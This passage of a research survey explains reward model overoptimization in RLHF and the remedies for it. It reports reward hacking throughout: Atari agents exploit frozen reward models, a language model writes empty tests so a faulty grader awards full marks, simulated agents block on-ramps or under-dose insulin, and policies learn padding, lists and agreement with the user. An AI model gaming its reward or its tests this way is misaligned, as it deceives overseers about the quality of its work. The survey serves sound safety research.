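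The judge also has to be independent of the reward model. People can fill this role, but they are slow and expensive. Bai and colleagues instead split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and scored the results with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model's scores fell below the first's. Larger reward models were more robust. The same split could provide a judge for best-of-n.

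Two such models may still share errors because the same crowdworkers labelled both halves, so the researchers do not consider the experiments conclusive. Bastani and colleagues found the same weakness in checking one predictive model with another.

For tasks with checkable answers, an automatic check can replace the judge. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each problem in mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other areas. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose. Benchmark scores are therefore a good guide when the goal is only to pick the best of a few responses.

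### Relearning

The most demanding test is relearning, in which the developer freezes the reward model, trains a new agent on it from scratch and measures how well that agent does at the real task. This test is especially informative when the reward model and the original agent were trained together, as in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues. In that setup, the agent's current behaviour determines which comparisons people make, so the reward model needs to be right only about that behaviour. The original agent can therefore behave well even if the final reward model would mislead a new agent.

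Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, gave early evidence that new agents can exploit a frozen reward model. They first trained agents on nine games using expert demonstrations and comparisons of short clips, most of which a program labelled according to the game's true score. They then froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained new agents on it. The new agents did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, although a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. They learned to exploit the reward model, so the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed. The researchers saw persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models, because in the original runs new comparisons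 could correct an exploit once the agent began to use it.

McKinney and colleagues studied relearning in more detail than the Atari paper did, and looked for what makes it fail. Their first experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward depends on its speed and the effort it uses. In each run, a program compared 2,000 pairs of short clips. It picked one clip from each pair at random, using Bradley-Terry probabilities computed from the true reward.

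The researchers varied how long the original agent trained, from 1 million to 8 million total steps, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. At each setting they trained ten reward models, then trained five new agents on each. When the original agents trained longer, they earned more true reward, but the new agents earned less. A developer who judged the reward models by the original agents' performance would therefore have chosen worse ones for training new agents.

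McKinney and colleagues think the explanation is the range of behaviour that the comparisons covered. An agent that trains for longer between rounds of comparisons soon runs well, so most of its clips show good running. In an example with 8 million steps, the clips were concentrated at high true rewards, while in one with 1 million steps they covered the whole range much more evenly. A reward model that has mostly compared good runs with slightly better ones may give poor guidance about how to get from flailing to running. The original agent no longer needs that guidance, but a new agent does because it starts with random movements.

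The second experiment shows more directly what happens where data are missing. The environment is a 20 by 20 grid, divided in half by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earns reward for staying in one half, called the inside. The original agents mostly stayed there, so the comparisons contained little information about the outside, and the reward model could accidentally give some outside cells very high rewards. The researchers call these errors "reward delusions". If the learned reward for an outside cell exceeds every learned reward inside, the best policy under the learned reward is to go to that cell.

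When the reward model was a single neural network, relearning produced some agents that did much better than the original ones, but almost as many that did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the researchers instead used the average of five networks, each trained on a different random resampling of the comparisons, every new agent did at least as well as the original agent from the same run. The original agents performed about the same with either reward model, so only relearning revealed the difference.

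Averaging helps because separately trained networks are unlikely to make their largest errors in the same places. If the errors in the 200 or so outside cells were independent and followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the highest error from one network would typically be about 2.7, and the highest average over five independent networks about 1.2. The errors of real networks are not fully independent, but McKinney and colleagues found that the highest rewards were lower with the ensemble.

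Training the original agent for longer did not always make relearning worse. In a simpler 10-by-10 grid, the new agents did just as well, even though the measured distance between the learned and true rewards eventually increased. The researchers caution that their environments are simple and that the Atari failures may have a different cause.

Relearning can produce poor results because the learning algorithm failed, even if the reward is good. Where the true reward is available, training another agent on it can help distinguish the two causes. A good result applies only to the algorithm tested, and a stronger one might still find an exploit.

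In the standard language-model recipe, the reward model is frozen before policy training begins, so every training run is a kind of relearning. But the policy starts from a base policy whose responses resemble the comparison data, rather than from random behaviour. Gaps like the one in HalfCheetah should therefore matter less at the start, though the policy can still reach reward delusions as it moves away from the data. The danger is greater when a developer reuses a reward model with a policy it wasn't designed for.

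### How well benchmarks predict training results

Malik and colleagues tested such reuse by training one language model with 17 different reward models, using the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The reward models that scored lowest on the benchmark also gave weaker results in training, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that scored around 60. The researchers reported the best version from each set of runs, which would hide any later decline and may explain part of this similarity.

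Results were much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models or were trained on different kinds of prompts. In those cases, even a reward model with one of the highest scores often failed to improve the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that good benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. They advise developers to apply the recipe for a successful reward model to their own policy instead of downloading the finished model.

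Adjusting how a benchmark counts errors has helped only a little. Shang and colleagues' theory implies that errors on responses scoring below the policy's average are usually harmless, so they designed an accuracy measure that ignores many of these errors. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, and used a separate reward model as the gold standard. The new measure usually predicted the language models' improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

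*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models reflect individual users' preferences, also has limited predictive power. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-n and 0.37 with their ranking after PPO. Two other benchmarks for personal preferences had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. So the correlation of 0.87 that Malik and colleagues found for best-of-n does not hold for every benchmark.

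For generative reward models, a developer can also check the reasons behind the verdicts. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same policy with two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had nearly identical accuracy. The proxy reward rose steadily in both runs, but on independent tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The paper then used Gemini 3 Pro, another language model, to check whether each correct verdict rested on the right reasons. The table gives each reward model's accuracy and the share of its correct verdicts that rested on the wrong reasons.

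| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Wrong reasons, Qwen3-14B | Wrong reasons, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and a generative reward model compares a sympathetic response with a cold one. The model prefers the sympathetic response, but only because that response contains a bulleted list. A benchmark would count this verdict as correct, but a policy trained on such verdicts could learn to write lists without becoming more sympathetic.

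Lai and colleagues compared several reward models and found that accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the performance of the policies trained on them. The share of verdicts that were correct for the right reasons had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. These figures probably overstate the advantage of checking reasons. The models' accuracies hardly differed, which makes a strong correlation with accuracy harder to find, and some of the models had been trained to give better reasons. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations against which it checked the models' reasons.

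### More accurate judges that train worse policies

Reasoning before giving a verdict often makes a generative reward model more accurate. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether it also makes the model better for training, using creative writing. The researchers trained a large "gold" judge on pairs of stories from Reddit, using readers' votes to decide which story was better. The gold judge agreed with the votes on 79 percent of new pairs. The researchers then used its labels on other pairs to train smaller judges of two kinds. "Thinking" judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while "answer-only" judges give the verdict alone.

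During policy training, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, and a small judge chose between them. The training algorithm then made stories like the chosen one more likely. The gold judge compared stories from different stages and runs, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings.

At every size, the thinking judges agreed with the gold judge on the fixed test set more often than the answer-only judges did. Yet training with the answer-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings, all except the one with the smallest policy. In five of the eight settings, the difference was larger than the random choice of comparisons would explain, though this calculation does not cover variation between training runs.

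When judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the thinking judge peaked at 803 Elo, and the one trained with the answer-only judge peaked at 961. At that gap, the second policy would win about 71 percent of comparisons with the first. The policy trained with the thinking judge later fell to 501, while a policy trained for the same time with an untrained thinking judge scored 542. The untrained judge had agreed with the gold judge on only about 60 percent of the test pairs, and the trained one on over 80 percent.

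Further training could also make a thinking judge more accurate but less useful. A version with 79.2 percent accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3 percent, so a developer choosing by accuracy alone would have picked the worse version.

The thinking judges learned by reinforcement learning and the answer-only judges by imitating the correct verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself was the cause. Raychev and colleagues suggest that training which rewards only the verdict may produce reasoning that works on the training stories but fails on new ones. Lai and colleagues found some support for this idea. Training Qwen3-14B to give correct verdicts raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1 to 75.5 percent, but it also raised the share of correct verdicts with the wrong reasons from 40.0 to 46.9 percent.

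A more serious problem is that the gold judge is itself a learned model. It learned from votes on human-written stories, and nobody checked whether it remained reliable on the very different stories the policies wrote later. It was also an answer-only judge from the same model family as the smaller judges, so it may have shared the answer-only judges' biases. In the 4-billion-parameter setting, 94 percent of the stories from the answer-only policy at its peak began with the same line, but the policy still received a high rating.

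Raychev and colleagues asked a different, much larger language model to compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy. It chose the answer-only story in 42 of them, close to an even split. With the 4-billion-parameter judges, it chose that story in only 17 of 40 pairs, although the Elo gap would predict about 28. The more accurate judge therefore trains the worse policy according to the gold judge, but people would have to compare the stories to show whether the writing was really worse.

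## Choosing how hard to optimize

Testing never finds all of a reward model's errors, so a developer also has to decide how far to optimize a policy for high scores. Too little optimization leaves some of what the reward model has learned from people unused, and too much lowers the true reward. The point where the true reward starts to fall differs from one reward model to the next, but experiments and theory give some guidance about where it lies, and developers can use several methods to stop near it.

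### The rise and fall of the true reward

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, observed this turning point with human judges. They used one reward model and KL penalties of different strengths to train policies to summarize Reddit posts, then asked labellers to compare the results with summaries by the posts' writers. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, labellers liked them less and less, contrary to the reward model's predictions, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. When the researchers instead optimized ROUGE, an older automatic measure of how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level, so the learned reward was still the better target.

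Gao and colleagues traced the curve in more detail with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The proxies trained on these labels had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers optimized a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

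A simple formula fitted the gold score for each method. In the table, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, whose gold score is set to zero. The constants a and b depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. The last two rows follow from the formulas by calculus.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(a − b·d) | d(a − b·log d) |
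| Value of d at the peak | a / 2b | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a² / 4b | b · exp(a/b − 1) |

The constant a describes the early gains, and b describes how quickly errors overtake them. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 0.8 when d is 2, a divergence of 4 nats, and falls back to zero at 16 nats. Halving b would move the peak to 16 nats and double its height.

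Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the base policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise in reward.

Larger reward models allowed more optimization. In reinforcement learning, a stayed about the same as the reward model grew, while b shrank. The peak is very sensitive to b. With a at 0.5, lowering b from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106. More comparisons also helped. Training on 8,000 different comparisons gave a much better gold score than training on 2,000, but training on the same 2,000 four times gave no better score than training on them once.

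"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. A developer who moves to a larger policy may therefore not need a tighter limit on divergence.

A gold reward model can itself be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", the correct answer, which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 by proxy score was about a tornado full of sharp debris and had a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer's. The paper's curves therefore show how a proxy's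 scores diverge from those of the gold model that labelled its data, but not the errors made by the gold model itself or by human labellers.

The same problem occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fit the performance of these algorithms, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for response length changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

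### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how a and b depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues looked for one by studying a simplified problem, in which every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy may use M comparisons and move K nats from the base policy. They prove that its average gain in true reward is limited:

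gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the share of all responses that are possible answers to a given prompt. The square root appears because the highest of n independent draws from a bell curve is typically about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. A policy with a budget of K nats can do roughly as well as picking the best of exp(K) draws, which gives √(2K). The comparisons impose a separate limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2M.

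With p = 1, the ceiling is 5.2 standard deviations for 300,000 comparisons and 5.6 for 3 million, so ten times as much labelling raises it by about 8 percent. Doubling the ceiling would take more than 10²² comparisons.

The formula also implies that raising the KL budget above log(1 + 2M), which is 13.3 nats with 300,000 comparisons, cannot raise the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues also construct a case in which the gain keeps growing until the budget reaches about log(p√(2M)), which is 6.7 nats here. They advise increasing the budget in proportion to log(pM), which adds between 1.2 and 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in data.

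This advice is more useful for changing a budget than for setting one. In best-of-n sampling, 6.7 nats corresponds to about 2,100 samples and 13.3 nats to about 1.6 million. Nobody knows the right value of p for a real dataset either, and with p at 0.001 the upper figure falls from 13.3 nats to 6.4. The theory also locates the point where gains end but can't locate where harm begins, because the proxy in the constructed case is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the data, and optimizing such an estimate too hard does no damage. Real reward models are less well calibrated, so optimizing them too hard can do damage.

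To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the number of samples at which best-of-n gave the highest gold score on new prompts. For the smallest proxies, the square root of log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, while M itself explained only 57.1 percent. Log M without the square root explained almost as much, 99.0 percent, so the experiment is stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. The pattern also held when random noise had reversed a third of the labels.

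The tests stopped at 8,192 samples, or 8 nats, and included no reinforcement learning, which uses far more divergence for the same improvement. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, divergence grew with the logarithm of the number of samples in best-of-n, but roughly with the square of the number of training steps in reinforcement learning. Some changes to a policy also increase the divergence without affecting either reward. A budget that suits best-of-n would therefore stop a reinforcement learning run much too early, so the developer has to measure a separate curve for each method.

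### KL penalties and caps

Gao and colleagues found that the usual KL penalty did little more than make the policy settle sooner, as if training had ended early. At a given divergence, a penalized policy had a higher proxy score than an unpenalized one, but its gold score was no better. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, a KL penalty means the developer does not have to choose when to stop, but it does not make the optimization itself any safer.

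The right penalty strength β depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, because the best policy depends only on the ratio of the scores to β. In the example with three responses, doubling the scores while keeping β at 0.5 would lower the true reward from 0.72 to −0.71. A developer who replaces the reward model therefore has to choose β again.

A cap on the divergence avoids this difficulty. The training program raises β when the divergence exceeds the cap and lowers it when the divergence is below the cap, so the scale of the scores no longer matters. However, a cap usually applies to the average over all prompts, so the policy can stay close to the base policy on most prompts and move far from it on the few where exploits increase the reward most. Neither a cap nor a penalty is reliable when the reward has heavy-tailed errors.

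### Best-of-n and quantilizers

Best-of-n has an advantage that follows from how it selects responses. Rank all possible responses by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Best-of-n makes a response at rank u more probable than before by a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses gives the KL divergence:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For 16 samples, this is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats. Using 256 samples takes sixteen times as much computation and adds only 2.7 nats. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that the formula gives an upper limit. The true divergence is smaller when many samples are identical or tie. With eight samples in the three-response example, the formula gives 1.20 nats, but the actual figure is 0.67.

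The factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ is never greater than n. With 16 samples, an exploit that the base policy produces once in a thousand responses can therefore make up at most 1.6 percent of the output, however high its reward score. A KL penalty doesn't guarantee such a limit, because a high enough score can outweigh the penalty. The drawback of best-of-n is that the developer has to generate n responses for each one a user sees.

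In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which is built around the same kind of guarantee. It ranks the base policy's outputs by proxy reward and chooses at random from the top fraction q. No output becomes more than 1/q times as probable as under the base policy, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's. The table applies this to the example with three responses, where 0.1 percent of the base policy's responses are exploits.

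| Fraction kept (q) | Good answers | Exploits | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.996 |
| 10% | 99% | 1% | 0.98 |
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 0.1% | 0% | 100% | −1 |

A smaller q makes the outcome worse here because half of the base policy's responses are already good. On a harder task, where only one response in a thousand is good, the developer would need a small q to find it and would have to accept more exploits. The guarantee also depends on the base policy. If the base policy causes a disaster once in a million actions, a quantilizer with q at 1 percent might cause one in every ten thousand. For language models, best-of-n with a modest n gives much the same protection, since taking the best of ten samples, like setting q to 10 percent, makes any output at most ten times as likely as it is under the base policy.

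### Stopping early

A developer can also let the policy train freely and stop before the true reward falls. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain geometrically why it falls and use the explanation to derive a stopping rule.

A policy's occupancy measure is a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected reward is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the corresponding rewards. The possible occupancy measures form a solid shape with flat faces, and each reward function has a direction in which it rises fastest. Training moves the policy roughly in the proxy reward's direction. If this is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, both rewards rise at first. When the policy reaches a face of the shape, it can't continue in the same direction, so it moves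 along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy reward but may lower the true reward.

Someone walking across a flat floor with walls is in the same position. Suppose the proxy rises fastest to the north and the true reward rises fastest 30 degrees west of north. Each step north raises the proxy by 1 and the true reward by 0.87. The walker then meets a wall that runs 70 degrees east of north. Each step along the wall still raises the proxy by 0.34 but lowers the true reward by 0.17.

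The stopping rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards. Training should stop once the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the fastest possible rate. With θ at 30 degrees, sin θ is 0.5, so the walker should stop at the wall. If the wall had run only 40 degrees east of north, the proxy would have kept rising at 0.77 per step, so the walker could have continued, and the true reward would have risen by 0.34 per step.

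Karwowski and colleagues trained on many random pairs of rewards in small simulated environments. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the runs. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost 10 to 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it has to prevent a fall for every possible true reward within the angle θ. If the true reward in the example rose fastest 30 degrees east of north, walking along the first wall would gain 0.77 per step, and the walker would have stopped unnecessarily. If θ is too small, the rule may give no protection.

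Nobody can compute a language model's occupancy measures exactly, and nobody knows the angle between a reward model and what people want. In practice, developers save versions of the policy during training and keep the one that an independent judge rates best. In the creative-writing experiment by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, this would have kept the version of the policy trained with the thinking judge from before it declined. The proxy score cannot replace the independent judge because it keeps rising during overoptimization. Choosing among saved versions is a form of best-of-n against the judge, so comparing twenty versions is safer than comparing two thousand.

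### Capping the reward

A developer can remove the incentive to raise the score beyond a certain level, instead of limiting how far the policy moves. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method of this kind, which Moskovitz and colleagues introduced in 2023. The developer trains several policies without a KL penalty, notes the proxy score at which each one's gold score peaks, and uses the lowest of these proxy scores as the target. In a new run, the policy has to reach the target while staying as close as possible to the base policy. The weight on the reward rises while the score is below the target and falls once it is above, so the policy has no incentive to exceed the target.

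Moskovitz and colleagues applied this to rewards with several components, giving each its own target. With a single target for the total, a policy could make up for poor accuracy by raising its friendliness score far beyond the range where that score is meaningful. Separate targets prevent this. However, finding where the true reward peaks requires a trustworthy measure of it and several complete training runs that the developer then discards. A target also doesn't constrain how the policy reaches it, so an exploit that scores exactly the target would satisfy it.

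### Other measures of distance

KL divergence is only one way to measure how far a policy has moved, and it is lenient towards rare outputs that become common. Chi-squared divergence uses the ratio of the two probabilities where KL uses its logarithm:

χ² = average over the trained policy's outputs of (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)

An output that has become 1,000 times as probable contributes 6.9 to the average under KL and 999 under chi-squared. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan recommend chi-squared in *Correlated Proxies* because it allows a guarantee. Suppose that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r on the base policy's outputs, and measure both gains in standard deviations on those outputs. Then

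true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

The proxy is the sum of a part proportional to the true reward and an error uncorrelated with the true reward on the base policy's outputs. A policy at a given χ² can shift the average of any quantity by at most √χ² standard deviations. The guarantee assumes the worst case, in which the error rises by that full amount.

In the example with three responses, r is 0.97. At β = 0.5, the policy has a χ² of 8, and the formula guarantees a true reward of at least 0.71, close to the actual value of 0.72. At β = 1/3, the KL divergence is about four times as large, but χ² rises to 188 and the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.10. Replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on √χ², at the strength the theorem recommends, gives a policy that produces exploits 2 percent of the time and has a true reward of 0.96, compared with 0.76 for the best KL penalty.

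The weakness of this approach is that the recommended penalty depends on r. A developer who sampled 1,000 responses and happened to see no exploit would measure a correlation of exactly 1, and the recommended penalty would be zero.

For agents that act over many steps, the paper also proposes penalizing differences from the base policy in occupancy measure, which is how often an agent reaches each situation and takes each action there. The standard KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each situation, but small changes to many actions can lead to very different situations. One of the paper's simulated agents gives insulin to patients with diabetes, under a proxy that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. By giving slightly less insulin each time, it stays close to the base policy's actions while glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. To estimate the divergence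 in occupancy measure, the researchers use the output of an additional network trained to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the base policy's. For a chatbot that writes a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

The table shows the true reward (higher is better) in four of the paper's environments. In the traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed, and an agent without a penalty learns to block the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway can go faster. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy leaves out the political damage that restrictions cause.

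| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

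Every penalty prevented disaster, and the occupancy penalty made a large difference in the glucose task. For the chatbot, the advantage of chi-squared over KL was smaller than the variation between training runs. In the pandemic simulation, even the better penalty achieved little of the gain that came from training on the true reward. The researchers also used the true reward to choose the best strength for each penalty, which a developer could not do. Chi-squared tended to work over a wider range of strengths, which may matter more in practice than its best result.

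### When a limit stops the learning

A penalty can prevent reward hacking simply by preventing the model from changing. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a faulty automatic grader. The grader ran a test function that the model could write itself, so an empty test earned full marks. The table gives the results under the system prompt used in training.

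| Training | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| With a standard KL penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| With a KL penalty under the default prompt only | 44.2% | 0.2% |

The standard penalty eliminated the hacking but also most of the improvement. In the last row, the researchers trained the model under one system prompt and penalized only changes in how it responded without a system prompt. This gave the model more freedom to learn and still suppressed the exploit, so where a penalty applies may matter as much as how strong it is.

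The differences in accuracy are small compared with the variation between runs, which reached 6.3 percentage points. In tests without a system prompt, unpenalized training did not improve accuracy, so the standard penalty had no gain to reduce. The fault was in a program that checks code, not in a learned reward. A learned reward might have many small errors instead of one large loophole, and a penalty could then involve a different tradeoff.

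### The same reward under different kinds of optimization

Whether a reward is safe can depend on how the developer optimizes it. Wahi illustrates this with exact calculations for a system with only five possible outputs and two alternative proxies.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
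| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The base policy has a true reward of 0.31. Under proxy A, best-of-n raises this to 0.68 with eight samples, but with thousands of samples it almost always selects e, and the true reward approaches 0.10. With the exponential formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the true reward similarly peaks at 0.67, then falls to 0.40 at the weakest penalty that Wahi considers. A third method, which represents prompt rewriting, can shift probability only along one fixed direction, between a and e, and only by a limited amount. At its limit, output e has a probability of 11 percent and the true reward is 0.60. The same proxy therefore fails under the first two methods but does well under the third.

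The restricted method offers no such protection with proxy B, which overrates the most common output. At its limit, the method lowers the true reward to 0.04. Best-of-n and the exponential formula also leave the true reward lower than at the start, so it is best not to optimize against proxy B at all. A developer could discover this without training, because the correlation between proxy B and the true reward is −0.43 on the base policy's own outputs. For proxy A the correlation is 0.93, so it would look like a good reward model on an ordinary sample, and only the limit on optimization would keep the policy away from e.

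## Making the reward model harder to exploit

Limiting how far the policy is optimized keeps it away from some of the reward model's errors, but developers can also try to remove the errors. Some errors are specific to one training run, and a second reward model trained on the same comparisons will make different ones. Others come from the comparisons themselves, so every reward model trained on that data tends to make the same mistakes. Most remedies work well on only one of these two kinds of error.

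### How shortcuts get into the comparisons

Length is the best-known shortcut. Longer answers often contain more useful material, so people have some reason to prefer them, but a labeller may give credit for length without checking the material. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard et al., 2024) lists length, bullet points and politeness as simple criteria that labellers fall back on when they are tired or the task is beyond their expertise.

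A slight preference in the data can become a large incentive. Suppose people choose the longer of two responses 55 percent of the time when it is 50 words longer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a score difference of 0.2. A reward model that learned to add 0.2 for every 50 words would add 2 for 500 words of padding. That is equivalent to predicting that 88 percent of people would prefer the padded response, though the labellers may never have seen a response like that.

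Reward models can learn a preference for formatting in the same way, because a list looks organised at a glance. But this preference isn't always visible in the data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found lists in about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected responses in a set of chatbot comparisons. Policies trained on reward models fitted to these comparisons still came to use lists in roughly half of their responses. Developers therefore can't find every shortcut by counting features in the comparisons.

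A reward model can learn to favour agreement with the user when labellers share the opinion expressed in the prompt. A response that endorses the opinion then looks correct to them, and the label records only their choice, not the reason for it. Confident wording has a similar advantage. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that reward models tend to give lower scores to correct answers that hedge.

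Wang and colleagues call such traits "survivor features" because they remain after training compresses many aspects of quality into one score. Policies learn them easily because adding a list or a compliment is much easier than reasoning better. Lamparth and colleagues describe an audit that tested 17 candidate traits on the open reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Ten of them raised the model's scores although a strong language model judged them harmful, including strange ones such as triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

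### Scoring with several models

The most studied remedy for accidental errors is an ensemble, a group of separately trained reward models that all score each response. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of combining the scores. The first takes their mean. The second takes the lowest score. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

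combined score = mean − λ · variance

where λ is a number that the developer chooses. The table shows how three reward models might score an ordinary answer and two exploits, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 · variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Exploit of model 1 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.50 | 0.20 | −0.06 |
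| Exploit of all three | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.00 | 2.80 | 2.99 |

Under the mean, model 1's error is large enough to rank the exploit above the ordinary answer. The variance penalty and the minimum both rank it below. The variance penalty's ranking depends on λ, though, and with λ = 0.1 the exploit would again score higher, by 1.19 to 1.00. The minimum has no such parameter, but a low score from a single model is enough to give a good answer a low rank. If the three models scored an excellent response at 3.0, 2.9 and 0.5, the minimum would rank it below the ordinary answer.

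Taking the minimum also assumes that the models' scores are comparable. A learned reward has no natural zero, so one model's scores might all be 10 points higher than the others', and that model would then almost never supply the minimum. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues add a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons and varied only the random seed, which sets the order of the data and the starting values of the last layer. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels. In half the experiments, they reversed 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers. They used the ensemble for best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, and for reinforcement learning.

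With reward models of 44 million parameters, the final gold score from best-of-n was about 30 percent higher with the ensemble than with an average single model. With the noisy labels, the gain was about 75 percent. The gold score never declined under the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did decline under the mean when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it entirely. A single reward model needed a KL penalty twenty times as strong, which lowered the gold score considerably. An ensemble of four or five models gave most of the benefit.

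The researchers also tracked how much the five models disagreed during reinforcement learning. With noisy labels, the variance of the models' scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on their mean score, but only about 20 percent with the variance penalty. This supports the explanation that a policy trained on the mean drifts towards responses that one or two models overrate.

However, the design favoured ensembles because the labels were reversed at random, whereas real labellers tend to err in favour of long or flattering responses.

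### When all the models make the same mistake

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on comparisons made by people and asked how different the members need to be. Fine-tuning one pretrained language model five times, with different seeds, gives five reward models that share everything learned in pretraining. So the researchers also pretrained five language models from scratch, differing only in the seed, and fine-tuned each five times. They did this at three model sizes and for three tasks.

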